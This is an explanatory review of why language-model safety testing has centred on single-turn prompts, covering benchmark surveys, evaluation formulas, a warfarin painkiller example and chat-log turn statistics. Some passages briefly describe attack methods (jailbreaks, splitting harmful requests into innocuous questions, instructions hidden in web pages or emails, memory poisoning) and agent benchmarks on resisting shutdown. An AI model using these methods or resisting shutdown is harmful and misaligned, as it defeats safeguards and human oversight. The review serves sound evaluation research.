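# Why safety research on language models has concentrated on single-turn dialogue, and what that focus has missed

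## What single-turn and multi-turn safety tests measure

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing and produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models. Before a release, developers test whether the model will do harmful things such as help with a crime, give dangerous medical advice or encourage self-harm. Outside researchers also run tests, often using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so readers can compare models.

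The most familiar kind of safety test scores a model's reply to a single message. Conversations with chatbots are often longer. A user may ask a question, read the answer, mention a personal detail, change the subject and later come back. How much we can infer about such a conversation from single-message scores depends on what each kind of test measures.

A turn here is one user message and the model's reply. (Some papers count every message as a turn, so ten turns in those papers are five here.) The history is everything said earlier in the conversation, and the model processes as much of it as fits before writing its next reply. A single-turn test sends one prompt with no history and scores the reply. A multi-turn test scores a reply, or a whole conversation, after two or more turns.

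### One prompt, one reply

Anthropic (2026) tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on 600 single-turn requests about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and half were legitimate questions. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. Testers track refusals of harmless requests, which they call over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

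Every single-turn safety test follows the same steps. Someone collects prompts, the model answers each one with no conversation history, a judge (a person or another model) decides whether each reply is unsafe, and the tester averages the verdicts. When the prompts are attempts to get a harmful answer, the average is usually called the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

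Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, wrote these steps down formally. Let $P$ be a prompt from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, $R = L(P)$ the reply of model $L$, and $s(R;P)$ a perfect verdict, equal to 1 if the reply is truly unsafe and 0 if not. What the tester wants to know is the expected rate of unsafe replies:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(L(P);P)\,]$$

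What the tester gets is an estimate of it, from $n$ prompts and an imperfect judge $J$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i;P_i)$$

The two can differ for several reasons. One is the model's settings. On a broader set of single prompts, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% with the claude.ai website's standing instructions. The prompts may also fail to represent $\mathcal{D}$. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from one published set and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy in question.

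The score also depends on the judge's errors. If a share $\alpha$ of the replies are truly unsafe, and the judge catches a share TPR of those and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, the expected score is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are each unsafe exactly half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each model's replies. One model scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

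### The warfarin case

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks about diet. The conversation moves on to a holiday and then to a long drive. Several turns later, the user says their back aches and asks which painkiller to buy.

Taken alone, that last message has a good answer. For back pain, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) recommends an anti-inflammatory medicine like ibuprofen and does not recommend paracetamol on its own. Its advice for someone on warfarin is nearly the opposite. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* tells patients to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin unless a doctor has agreed, since both raise the chance of bleeding, and describes paracetamol as safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain.

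The danger is not a technicality. Penner, Gavan and colleagues (2022), in *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk…*, followed patients on warfarin and related drugs through English health records. They counted about 45 major bleeds per 1,000 patient-years while patients also had a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller, against 17 without one, and estimated that the combination multiplied the risk by 2.77. (The study observed prescriptions, so it cannot rule out other differences between the groups, and it did not cover painkillers that people buy for themselves.)

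So in a single-turn test that contains only the painkiller question, the judge would be right to pass a reply recommending ibuprofen, giving $s(R;P)=0$. When the judge also sees the history, the same reply scores 1. A more careful reply might add, as NHS 111 Wales does, that anti-inflammatories may not suit everyone and that a pharmacist can advise. That helps, but it leaves the user to make a connection that the model already had all the facts to make.

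Published tests include similar cases. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 273 conversations. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions in passing that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. Models still make mistakes on such items. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a MultiChallenge user who mentions high blood pressure and a wish to lose weight, then later asks for a plan to train with a partner who has asthma and wants to build muscle. Before further training, the model allowed for the partner's asthma in every attempt but never planned for the user's own weight loss, and four attempts also left out the blood pressure. Across three items that depend on remembering a fact about the user, the model mentioned such a fact in its reasoning in 18 of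 24 attempts, but none of the 24 passed, so recalling the fact was evidently not enough to get it into the answer.

A single prompt can include this sort of context. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check medical advice, includes a short description of a 72-year-old man who takes both warfarin and a daily aspirin. But whoever writes such a prompt has already picked out the two facts that matter and put them together, which a model in a real conversation has to do for itself.

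### A whole conversation as the thing tested

In a conversation each reply depends on what came before, and so does each user message. Write $q_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ for the reply, and $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$ for the history before that turn. Let $U$ stand for the way the user picks the next message. User and model then generate a conversation $\tau$ of $T$ turns jointly, with probability

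$$p(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} U(q_t \mid h_t)\; L(r_t \mid h_t, q_t)$$

and the rate of unsafe conversations is

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\,[\,s(\tau)\,]$$

where $s(\tau)$ is now a verdict on the conversation. The notation is close to that of Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction. They treat the single exchange as the collapsed case of a conversation: set $T=1$, the history is empty, and $\beta$ turns back into $\alpha$.

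The user now appears in the formula, so $\beta$ describes a model paired with a kind of user. The same model can have a low rate with people who state their medicines plainly and a high one with people who mention them once and move on. The tester also has to choose a rule for $s(\tau)$. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues score only the last reply. Anthropic's multi-turn election test requires the model to behave appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the whole conversation. A judge can also read the whole exchange and assess its combined effect.

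These choices make it easy to compare numbers that measure different things. If a model gives an unsafe reply to 1% of messages regardless of what came before, its chance of at least one unsafe reply over five turns is $1-0.99^5$, or about 4.9%. The conversation's failure rate is nearly five times the single-turn rate, even though earlier messages have no effect on the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem within single-turn testing. One study had compared an attack that got a single try per request with an attack that got 392, and at 392 tries a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

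In Anthropic's multi-turn election test, another model played a user who tried over several messages to get the tested model to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of conversations on its own and 98% with the website's instructions, compared with 93% and 87% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 had no failures on the single prompts, but its 1–2% failure rate in conversations does not show that conversation is riskier, because each conversation gave the simulated user several tries. Comparing the two models is much safer, since both models' rates are per conversation.

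Safety scores also depend on what the judge is shown. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model score identical replies to health and money questions twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of the person asking. With the profile, the average for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. The researchers did no large-scale check of the judge against human experts, and they warn against reading much into the exact numbers. But scores fell for all three models they tested, and adding up to five personal details to the prompt did not fully close the gap. The tests used single questions, so a judge can miss relevant context even when there is no earlier conversation.

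### Who plays the user

A tester has three ways to supply $U$.

The easiest multi-turn test to run uses a fixed transcript. The tester writes or collects a conversation in advance, gives it to the model and scores the next reply. MultiChallenge works this way, with conversations that average five turns. For each conversation, a human writes a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contains nuts. For the warfarin case, the question might be whether the reply recommends ibuprofen or aspirin. Judges with these questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, against 36% for judges that had only the raw conversation. But nothing the model writes can change what the user does. A good model might have warned about painkillers when warfarin first came up, and the user might then never have asked about them.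 In a fixed transcript the user asks anyway, and the earlier replies often come from another model.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side and reacts to each reply, as in Anthropic's election test, so the conversation can branch. For example, if the chatbot asks about other medicines, a simulated patient can answer. A separate difficulty is that the simulated user may not closely resemble a real person.

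Using real people removes that doubt but introduces other problems. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider controlled studies with participants better suited to specific hypotheses than to broad testing, because they are costly and somewhat artificial. Logs of real conversations have far better ecological validity (they closely resemble real use), but companies hold most of them, and researchers can rarely use them to establish cause and effect. When a tester replays a log to a different model, the user's messages are also fixed, so they still respond to the original model's answers.

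### Three ways to miss harm

Messages can be harmless individually but harmful together. Ibrahim and colleagues use "compositional" for behaviour that looks benign in each reply but becomes worrying through repetition. For example, a compliment in one reply is ordinary politeness, but a compliment in every reply for a month may not be. The warfarin case is similar but doesn't involve repetition, since the mention of warfarin and the advice to take ibuprofen are each unobjectionable until someone reads them together. The same is true of a harmful request that a user splits into innocent-looking questions. A judge can catch all of these if it reads the complete transcript as a whole.

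Other behaviour appears only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues call this "emergent". Their example is a model presenting itself as having a self, feelings or a relationship with the user, which earlier work found disproportionately in later turns. Similarly, a model might account for the warfarin if the painkiller question came next but overlook it after twenty turns about the holiday. A better judge would not help a single-turn test catch such behaviour, because the model produces the relevant reply only after the earlier turns.

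Harm can also lie in the effect on the user, which no verdict $s(\tau)$ on the text can establish, however long the conversation. A judge can determine that a reply contains manipulative language, but as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether the language changed the user's decision. Nor can a judge tell from a warm reply whether the user has come to depend on the chatbot. Researchers have to study users to measure these effects. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, once experiments with people have tied a particular model behaviour to a particular effect, a cheaper static test for the behaviour can stand in for measuring the effect.

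### The claim from 2024

Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Speak Out of Turn* that earlier studies had focused predominantly on single-turn dialogue and ignored the risks of multi-turn dialogue, "a crucial mode through which humans derive information from LLMs". They were criticizing in particular research on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer what its training taught it to refuse. They acknowledged that some earlier red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, had used several turns, though within a single topic.

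The sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is that research has concentrated on single turns. Researchers can check this by counting tests, but the answer may depend on whether they count published benchmarks or developers' release tests. Anthropic's release tests already include both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Another claim is that people get information from chatbots over several turns. Researchers can check this with conversation logs, as long as they separate looking things up from writing code or passing the time.

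The claim that single-turn tests miss real risk is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires comparisons that hold the model, the harmful aim, the judge and the number of tries constant and change only whether the request comes in one message or several. Zhou and colleagues ran experiments of roughly this kind, splitting harmful requests into milder questions. One of the three claims can also be true while another is false. For example, if single-turn scores turned out to predict closely how models behave in conversation, research could be as concentrated on single-turn dialogue as Zhou and colleagues said and still have missed very little.

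## How much safety testing has been single-turn

Several groups have reviewed safety benchmarks. They counted slightly different things, but their figures show that most published benchmarks test one message at a time. We can learn much less from these reviews about how developers test models before release, because developers keep many of those tests private.

### Conversations came first

Before ChatGPT, many chatbot safety researchers studied conversations. In 2019, Emily Dinan and colleagues asked people to write offensive messages that a detector would miss, some as replies within a dialogue. In 2021, Jing Xu and colleagues built the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset by having people chat with bots and try to provoke unsafe replies. Anthropic ran similar sessions with its own models in 2022 and released the transcripts.

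The focus soon changed. In April 2025, Röttger's *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* listed 55 datasets that cover several aspects of safety. Ten of them date from before 2023, and seven of those ten come from papers with "dialogue", "conversation" or "conversational" in the title. Only one of the 45 later datasets does. (Titles are a rough guide. "Dialogue agent" used to be a common name for any chatbot, so part of the drop may be a change of vocabulary.)

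Many later researchers worked from lists of harmful requests. AdvBench, by Andy Zou and colleagues (2023), has 520 of them, and HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2024), has 510. Each item describes one thing a model should refuse to do. A researcher with a new jailbreak can apply it to every item and report an attack success rate without writing any conversations.

Other datasets then borrowed from these lists, and the borrowed requests stayed single-turn unless someone rewrote them. According to Röttger, the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench come partly from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the 1,442 prompts of SG-Bench come partly from AdvBench. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) found in *SafetyPrompts* that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023.

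### 144 datasets, but no count of turns

*SafetyPrompts* reviews 144 datasets released between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. Röttger and colleagues began with a list of 44, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found 49 more by following references. They included only text datasets that anyone can download, so the review leaves out companies' internal tests. Researchers published nine of the datasets by the end of 2020, 33 in 2021 and 2022, and 102 in 2023 and 2024.

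The review sorts the datasets by format. In 88 of them, the entries are open-ended questions or instructions like those people type into a chatbot. Another 24 consist of multiple-choice questions, and in nine the model has to complete a sentence or fill in a missing word, a format that suited models from before the chatbot era. The remaining 23 use other formats.

Röttger and colleagues use "chat-style" for anything that fits naturally into a chat, including a lone question, so each of the 88 chat-style datasets could be single-turn or multi-turn. The sentence-completion and multiple-choice sets are very probably single-turn. Röttger and colleagues don't count the multi-turn datasets, but they recorded the unit of each entry (their example of a unit is "conversation") and released the spreadsheet, so a count would not require a new review.

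The review gives more detail about who wrote the test items. People, mostly the researchers themselves, wrote about half of the datasets by hand. Another 26 datasets use templates, in which a program fills the gaps in a sentence with different words. Since 2023, language models have written 21 entire datasets. Very few datasets contain natural exchanges between users and models. The closest are usually messages from paid crowdworkers or from people competing to trick a model.

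Röttger and colleagues conclude that the datasets mostly do not reflect real use. They mention growing interest in jailbreaks, which accounts for 13 datasets since August 2023. These datasets may represent a sophisticated attacker well, but they leave out vulnerable people who mean no harm, such as the warfarin user.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite this review and a 2023 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues when they write that most safety evaluations judge individual responses to prompts that researchers wrote. The figures published in *SafetyPrompts* support the claim about who wrote the prompts more directly than the claim about individual responses. Ibrahim and colleagues identify two gaps from the two reviews. The "methodological" gap is that multi-turn evaluations are scarce and mostly assume a user with bad intentions. The resulting "coverage" gap is that researchers have few tests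 for harms that arise through repeated ordinary use.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that about 9% of papers at two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 involved human data. That figure does not measure how much safety testing was single-turn because, as they point out, a study in which people rate single replies is still a static test, and a fully automated test can be interactive if a simulated user responds to the model.

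### What the 68% figure includes

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and classified 143 of them (68%) as single-turn.

The share of multi-turn benchmarks must be below the remaining 32%, perhaps well below, because some of those benchmarks contain no conversation. Yu and colleagues call a benchmark single-turn only if it tests a model through one question and one answer, with no contextual information and no repeated trials. HarmBench does not meet this definition, even though it contains no conversation. In one of its settings, the tester inserts a harmful request into jailbreak templates that people had used in the wild, and sends the result as the user's message. JailbreakBench also falls outside the single-turn group, although it is a list of single requests. So do several tests of AI agents, and the reviewers marked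 the question as not applicable for a few benchmarks.

Another error makes the 68% too high. The reviewers defined AI safety broadly, and their 143 single-turn benchmarks include one on the fairness of medical image analysis and another on the fairness of software that enlarges pictures. Nobody holds a conversation with such systems, so these benchmarks aren't evidence of a preference for single turns. Removing all of them would lower the single-turn share, but we would have to remove 76 of the 143 to bring it down to 50%, even if we kept all 67 of the other benchmarks.

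The sample is another reason for caution. Yu and colleagues searched major conferences and a preprint library for papers that mentioned benchmarks along with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They classified benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new patterns, at around 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but it does not produce a random sample, and they describe their exact counts as indicative. I would read the result as roughly two thirds.

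The same review shows that tests rarely respond to what the model does. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 rely on a fixed dataset. Only 143 are single-turn, so at least 43 of the other 67 also use fixed data. Some of these are agent tests, where the tasks are fixed but the environment may still react to the model. In the others, nothing the model writes can change what it receives next.

AIR-Bench 2024 takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and Yu and colleagues praise it for documenting that coverage. But it tests every category through single-turn interactions, so its score includes no cases of manipulation that builds up over a conversation. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly state which risks they leave out, so readers often have to notice such omissions themselves.

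### What developers reported in 2024

Academic benchmarks matter less if developers test their models in other ways. To see whether they do, Röttger and colleagues read what developers had published about the 50 models ranked highest on a public leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 separate releases.

For 13 of the 29, the developers reported no safety results at all. One of these was OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list, whose announcement mentioned safety measures but gave no figures. The other 16 releases came with at least some numbers, and 13 of those included results on an open dataset. Developers used only 14 open datasets across all the releases, six of them just once. These were the five most common:

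| Dataset | What it tests | Releases reporting it | Classification by Yu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 8 | Single-turn |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers to questions | 6 | Single-turn |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Responses to varied attacks by people | 3 | Not single-turn |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity when completing text | 3 | Single-turn |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity when completing text | 3 | Single-turn |

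Four of the five datasets are single-turn, and two of those consist of text for a model to continue, which is not how people use chatbots. The fifth, AnthropicRedTeam, is the set of transcripts from 2022. Röttger and colleagues do not report whether developers ran whole conversations from it or only the opening requests.

The safety datasets that appeared most often in nine popular collections of benchmarks for comparing models were TruthfulQA, RealToxicityPrompts, BBQ, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and ETHICS. Yu and colleagues classify the first five as single-turn.

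However, 11 of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on private data that the developers did not describe, and three relied only on such data. Those private tests may have included multi-turn conversations, so the review shows that the safety results developers published on open datasets were mostly single-turn in mid-2024, but not that their testing as a whole was.

Anthropic's 2026 election tests included conversations as well as single prompts, but the simulated user in those conversations was trying to make the model break the rules. A user who argues with the model for several turns is very different from one who mentions a medicine and moves on, so a developer can run multi-turn tests before every release and still have the second gap that Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

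### Agents take many steps, often after one message

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or browsing the web. Even a simple task can take an agent many steps, but a test with many steps can still be single-turn. If a user makes one request and the agent then calls eight tools, the user has sent only one message.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. One of them, AgentHarm, has 110 basic tasks in which someone asks an agent to do something harmful, such as commit fraud, and the agent needs two to eight tools to do it. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful plan, but not whether an agent that refused at first would agree after a longer exchange.

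Li and colleagues found that a user's harmful request is the main pressure on the agent in only four of the 40 benchmarks. In 13, the main pressure comes from the agent's surroundings, typically from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. The others involve several agents interacting, tasks that reward breaking a rule, or tendencies of the agent itself, such as resisting being switched off.

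The reviewers conclude that no benchmark "systematically measures how safety degrades over extended interaction". Among those that come closer, OpenAgentSafety has 356 multi-turn tasks with real tools, and AgentLAB has 644 test cases of attacks that unfold over a long period, including attempts to shift an agent's objective or plant false information in its memory. Li and colleagues regard even the benchmarks with lasting memory as mostly snapshots of attacks. They want future benchmarks to follow each agent through at least ten sessions and check whether its behaviour drifts or it keeps applying outdated rules.

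They also describe a gap that involves no attacker. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to process, its software may replace the history with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may stop following it. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this. A single-turn test could not, because it has no history to summarize.

These conclusions depend heavily on judgement, because one author made the initial assessment of which risks each benchmark covers. But one good counterexample would refute the claim about extended interaction, which applies only to benchmarks that appeared by March 2026.

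### Newer multi-turn benchmarks

Since 2024, researchers have published more safety benchmarks made specifically for conversations. CoSafe (2024), the only recent dataset in Röttger's list with "dialogue" in its title, tests coreference, where a later message refers back to something earlier. For example, a user might name a dangerous object in one message and ask how to make "it" in a later one. SafeDialBench, SafeMT and MultiBreak are later multi-turn benchmarks.

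Yu and colleagues built their own small benchmark, which is closer to everyday use. It presents chatbots with mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers, who may describe the problem directly, hint at it, present it as fiction or reveal it over several turns. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and used a language model to rate the replies for qualities such as empathy and responsiveness. Its ratings exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30 items, and most disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning that the teenager had not stated outright. The benchmark is only a demonstration, but it shows that researchers can test safety over several turns without including an attacker.

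Some researchers have also begun to study ordinary use without writing a benchmark. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a small but growing body of work that uses logs of real conversations and simulated users, mostly to study people's emotional use of chatbots. Reviews of benchmarks and datasets can easily miss this work, since a study of private logs may produce no test items that others can run.

### Whether "predominantly single-turn" still holds

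Most published safety benchmarks are single-turn. The 68% figure is imprecise, but its errors would have to be very large, and nearly all in one direction, for the true share to be below half. The most widely used datasets are also single-turn, which matters more for everyday practice than the number of benchmarks, because a new multi-turn benchmark adds to the count even if nobody uses it.

The reviews don't show how fast this is changing. They count benchmarks accumulated over several years, and neither *SafetyPrompts* nor Yu and colleagues give the multi-turn share for each year. Even if half of all new safety benchmarks were now multi-turn, the total could remain mostly single-turn for some time.

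The evidence for a single-turn focus is much weaker for developers' own testing than for public research. The best systematic evidence dates from July 2024, when nearly half of the leading releases had no published safety results, and covers only what developers chose to publish. Anthropic uses both single-turn and multi-turn tests, but that doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere or how much of the company's total testing is multi-turn. Zhou and colleagues' description was fair for the public research of 2024. Applying it to developers today would require comparing their current release reports test by test, recording whether each test involved a conversation and, if so, whether the user was an attacker or an ordinary person.

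## How people use chatbots to find information over several turns

Zhou and colleagues also claimed that conversation over several turns is a crucial way for people to get information from language models. Single-turn tests would resemble real use quite well if nearly everyone asked one question and left. In most of the available logs, the majority of conversations end after one turn, but the longer ones contain so many messages that, in several large logs, at least half of all turns are follow-ups. Follow-ups are less common on services that people use mainly for search.

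### Why one question may not be enough

Library researchers studied this problem long before chatbots existed. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 2015; first published in 1968) described four levels of need behind a question to a librarian. A person begins with a need they cannot yet express (the "visceral" need), forms a rough idea of it (the "conscious" need) and turns that into a proper question (the "formalized" need). They then adapt the question to what they expect the library to have, and ask that version (the "compromised" need).

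In Taylor's account, the librarian has to work backwards from the compromised question by finding out the subject, the reason for asking, something about the person, how the question fits the library's filing system, and what kind of answer the person expects. The warfarin user's question about painkillers is compromised in the same sense. A pharmacist who worked like Taylor's librarian would ask about the person as well as the pain, and would probably learn about the warfarin within a turn or two.

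In 1980, Nicholas Belkin described an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which someone knows that their understanding has a gap but cannot specify what would fill it. Telling them to ask a better question therefore does not solve the problem. For example, a person who keeps feeling dizzy may not know whether to ask about blood pressure, the inner ear or a new medicine, but they can describe the dizziness and react to an answer.

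In 1989, Marcia Bates compared searching for information to picking berries, because people collect it a little at a time and each find can change what they look for next. A person may only be able to think of a second question after reading the first answer, so a follow-up doesn't necessarily mean the first answer was bad.

In 2017, Filip Radlinski and Nick Craswell applied similar ideas to software in a theoretical framework for conversational search. Their ideal system helps users work out and express what they need, makes clear what it can do, remembers what they said earlier, and can recommend several items that go well together. Either side can take the initiative, so the system can ask questions too. The length of a conversation therefore depends partly on the chatbot's design. For example, a chatbot that asks about other medicines before recommending a painkiller adds a turn that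 the user did not plan.

These theories explain why a search might need several turns, but not how often people bother to continue. Web search is a useful comparison, since people bring the same half-formed needs to it. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of searches by AI agents, cites earlier logs in which people made 1.7 queries per session and 77.6% of sessions had only one query. (A single query can still lead someone to read several pages, which a count of queries leaves out.)

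### What the conversation logs show

Companies rarely release their chat logs, partly for privacy reasons, so researchers have mostly used conversations from people who agreed to be recorded or who published their own conversations.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues built *WildChat* (2024) by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who let them keep the transcripts. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations, averaging 2.52 turns. About 41% had more than one turn and 3.7% had more than ten.

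WildChat's users are not typical. They found the free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site used mainly by AI developers. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that they most resembled the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of a sample of WildChat's English conversations and found that 61.9% were requests for help with writing and only 6.3% were requests for factual information.

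Conversations are shorter on average in a larger release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists this release as having 3.2 million conversations, with an average of 1.61 turns. Automated traffic probably explains much of the drop. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later data, caused by many prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. A program that sends each prompt separately produces a one-turn "conversation" every time. However, WildChat conversations were already getting slightly shorter before September 2024, the cutoff Hicke and Tomlinson used to avoid most of this traffic.

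LMSYS-Chat-1M, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, contains a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare models. The conversations average 2.02 turns. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 67% consist of one message and one reply. Visitors who came to compare models may have had little reason to continue once they had seen the answers.

### Why shared conversations run long

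Yan and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations that people had published through links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. These conversations average 4.62 turns, nearly twice the average for the original WildChat. The median is two, so a minority of very long conversations raises the average.

An older collection of shared conversations, ShareGPT, has the same pattern. Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023), in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, counted an average of 16.48 messages and a median of six, or about eight turns and three turns. (Zhao and colleagues list a ShareGPT collection of similar size with an average of 3.51 turns, so the average of eight is very rough.)

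Shared conversations are long partly because people choose which ones to share, and a long conversation has more chances to contain something funny or useful than a single question about the capital of Mongolia. Suppose half of all conversations have one turn and half have five, for an average of three. If people are five times as likely to share the longer kind, five in six shared conversations will have five turns, and the average will rise to about 4.3.

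Some ShareGPT conversations have more than 700 messages, which Deng and colleagues attribute to users changing topics without starting a new chat. So a long conversation may contain several short searches.

A more recent comparison of platforms, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), used English conversations from ShareChat and WildChat and reported a median length of one for Perplexity, an AI search engine, and three for shared ChatGPT conversations. Length here counts pairs of a reply and the user's next message, so a length of one means that the user wrote two messages, and the data exclude every conversation that ended after the first reply. In the full ShareChat collection, the median is one turn for Perplexity, Grok and Gemini, and two for ChatGPT and Claude.

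### Counting turns instead of conversations

WildChat conversations average 2.52 turns, and 59% have only one. In 100 typical conversations, the 59 single-turn ones would therefore account for 23% of the 252 turns. The other 41 would contain the remaining 193 turns (77%), an average of 4.7 each. Across all 100 conversations, 152 turns (60%) would be follow-ups to an opening turn.

More generally, let $p_k$ be the share of conversations with $k$ turns and $m$ the average number of turns. The chance that a randomly chosen turn comes from a conversation of length $k$ is

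$$\frac{k\,p_k}{m}$$

and the share of all turns that are follow-ups is

$$1-\frac{1}{m}.$$

Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations have more than ten turns, but together they contain at least 16% of all turns, a minimum that assumes each has only 11.

The same calculation works for any log with a known average, and the last column of the table is calculated from the averages. The table also includes two logs with much more information seeking, Search Arena and Bing Copilot. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations with chatbots that can search the web.

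| Log | Source | Average turns | Conversations with more than one turn | Follow-ups as a share of all turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat, to May 2024 | Zhao and colleagues | 2.52 | 41% | 60% |
| WildChat, to July 2025 | Yan and colleagues | 1.61 | At most half | 38% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Jin and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | 2.02 | Under 33% | 50% |
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | Hicke and Tomlinson | About 2.3 | Not reported | 56% |
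| Search Arena, 2025 | Miroyan and colleagues | At least 1.39 | 22.4% | At least 28% |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | Yan and colleagues | 5.28 | At least half | 81% |
| Shared Perplexity conversations | Yan and colleagues | 1.41 | At most half | 29% |

Counting conversations shows what a typical visit to a chatbot is like, and most visits are short. But a study of how many of a model's replies are unsafe should count turns, because every reply could do harm. Single-turn tests resemble only opening turns, which make up 40% of the turns in the original WildChat but as many as 72% in Search Arena.

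### How much chatbot use is information seeking

The best evidence on what people use chatbots for comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them. The sample covers only personal accounts and excludes users who said they were under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

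The share of messages that Chatterji and colleagues classed as "Seeking Information" rose from 14% in July 2024 to 24% a year later. This category is fairly narrow, covering facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A request for a training plan suited to the user's own fitness belongs to "Practical Guidance", as does health advice. That category stayed at about 29%. Chatterji and colleagues say the chatbot can adapt practical guidance through follow-up, so the "Seeking Information" figure leaves out much of the advice that Taylor would expect to need negotiation.

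In their other, broader classification, they counted 49% of messages as "asking", where the user wants information or advice, 40% as "doing", where the user wants the chatbot to produce something, and 11% as "expressing", where the user wants neither. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 49% would be nearly 1.3 billion a day.

We can't tell from these shares how long the conversations were. A topic with a quarter of all messages could have many short conversations or a few long ones. Chatterji and colleagues also sampled one message per conversation, however long it was. The weights they describe adjust for the number of messages sent each day, but don't appear to adjust for conversation length. If conversations about health run longer than those about translation, the study may understate the share of messages about health.

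The method does show that some messages depend on earlier ones. The classifier received up to ten previous messages along with the one it had to sort. Chatterji and colleagues explain why with an invented example, in which a user asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes only "10 more", which is unclear without the earlier request. A single-turn test could not include such a message without rewriting it.

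OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and sorts them by the same three purposes. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that asking was still the largest category outside work in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The increase could equally come from longer conversations or from more of them.

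### Quick facts and longer advice

Several smaller sources combine purpose and length, and they do not all agree.

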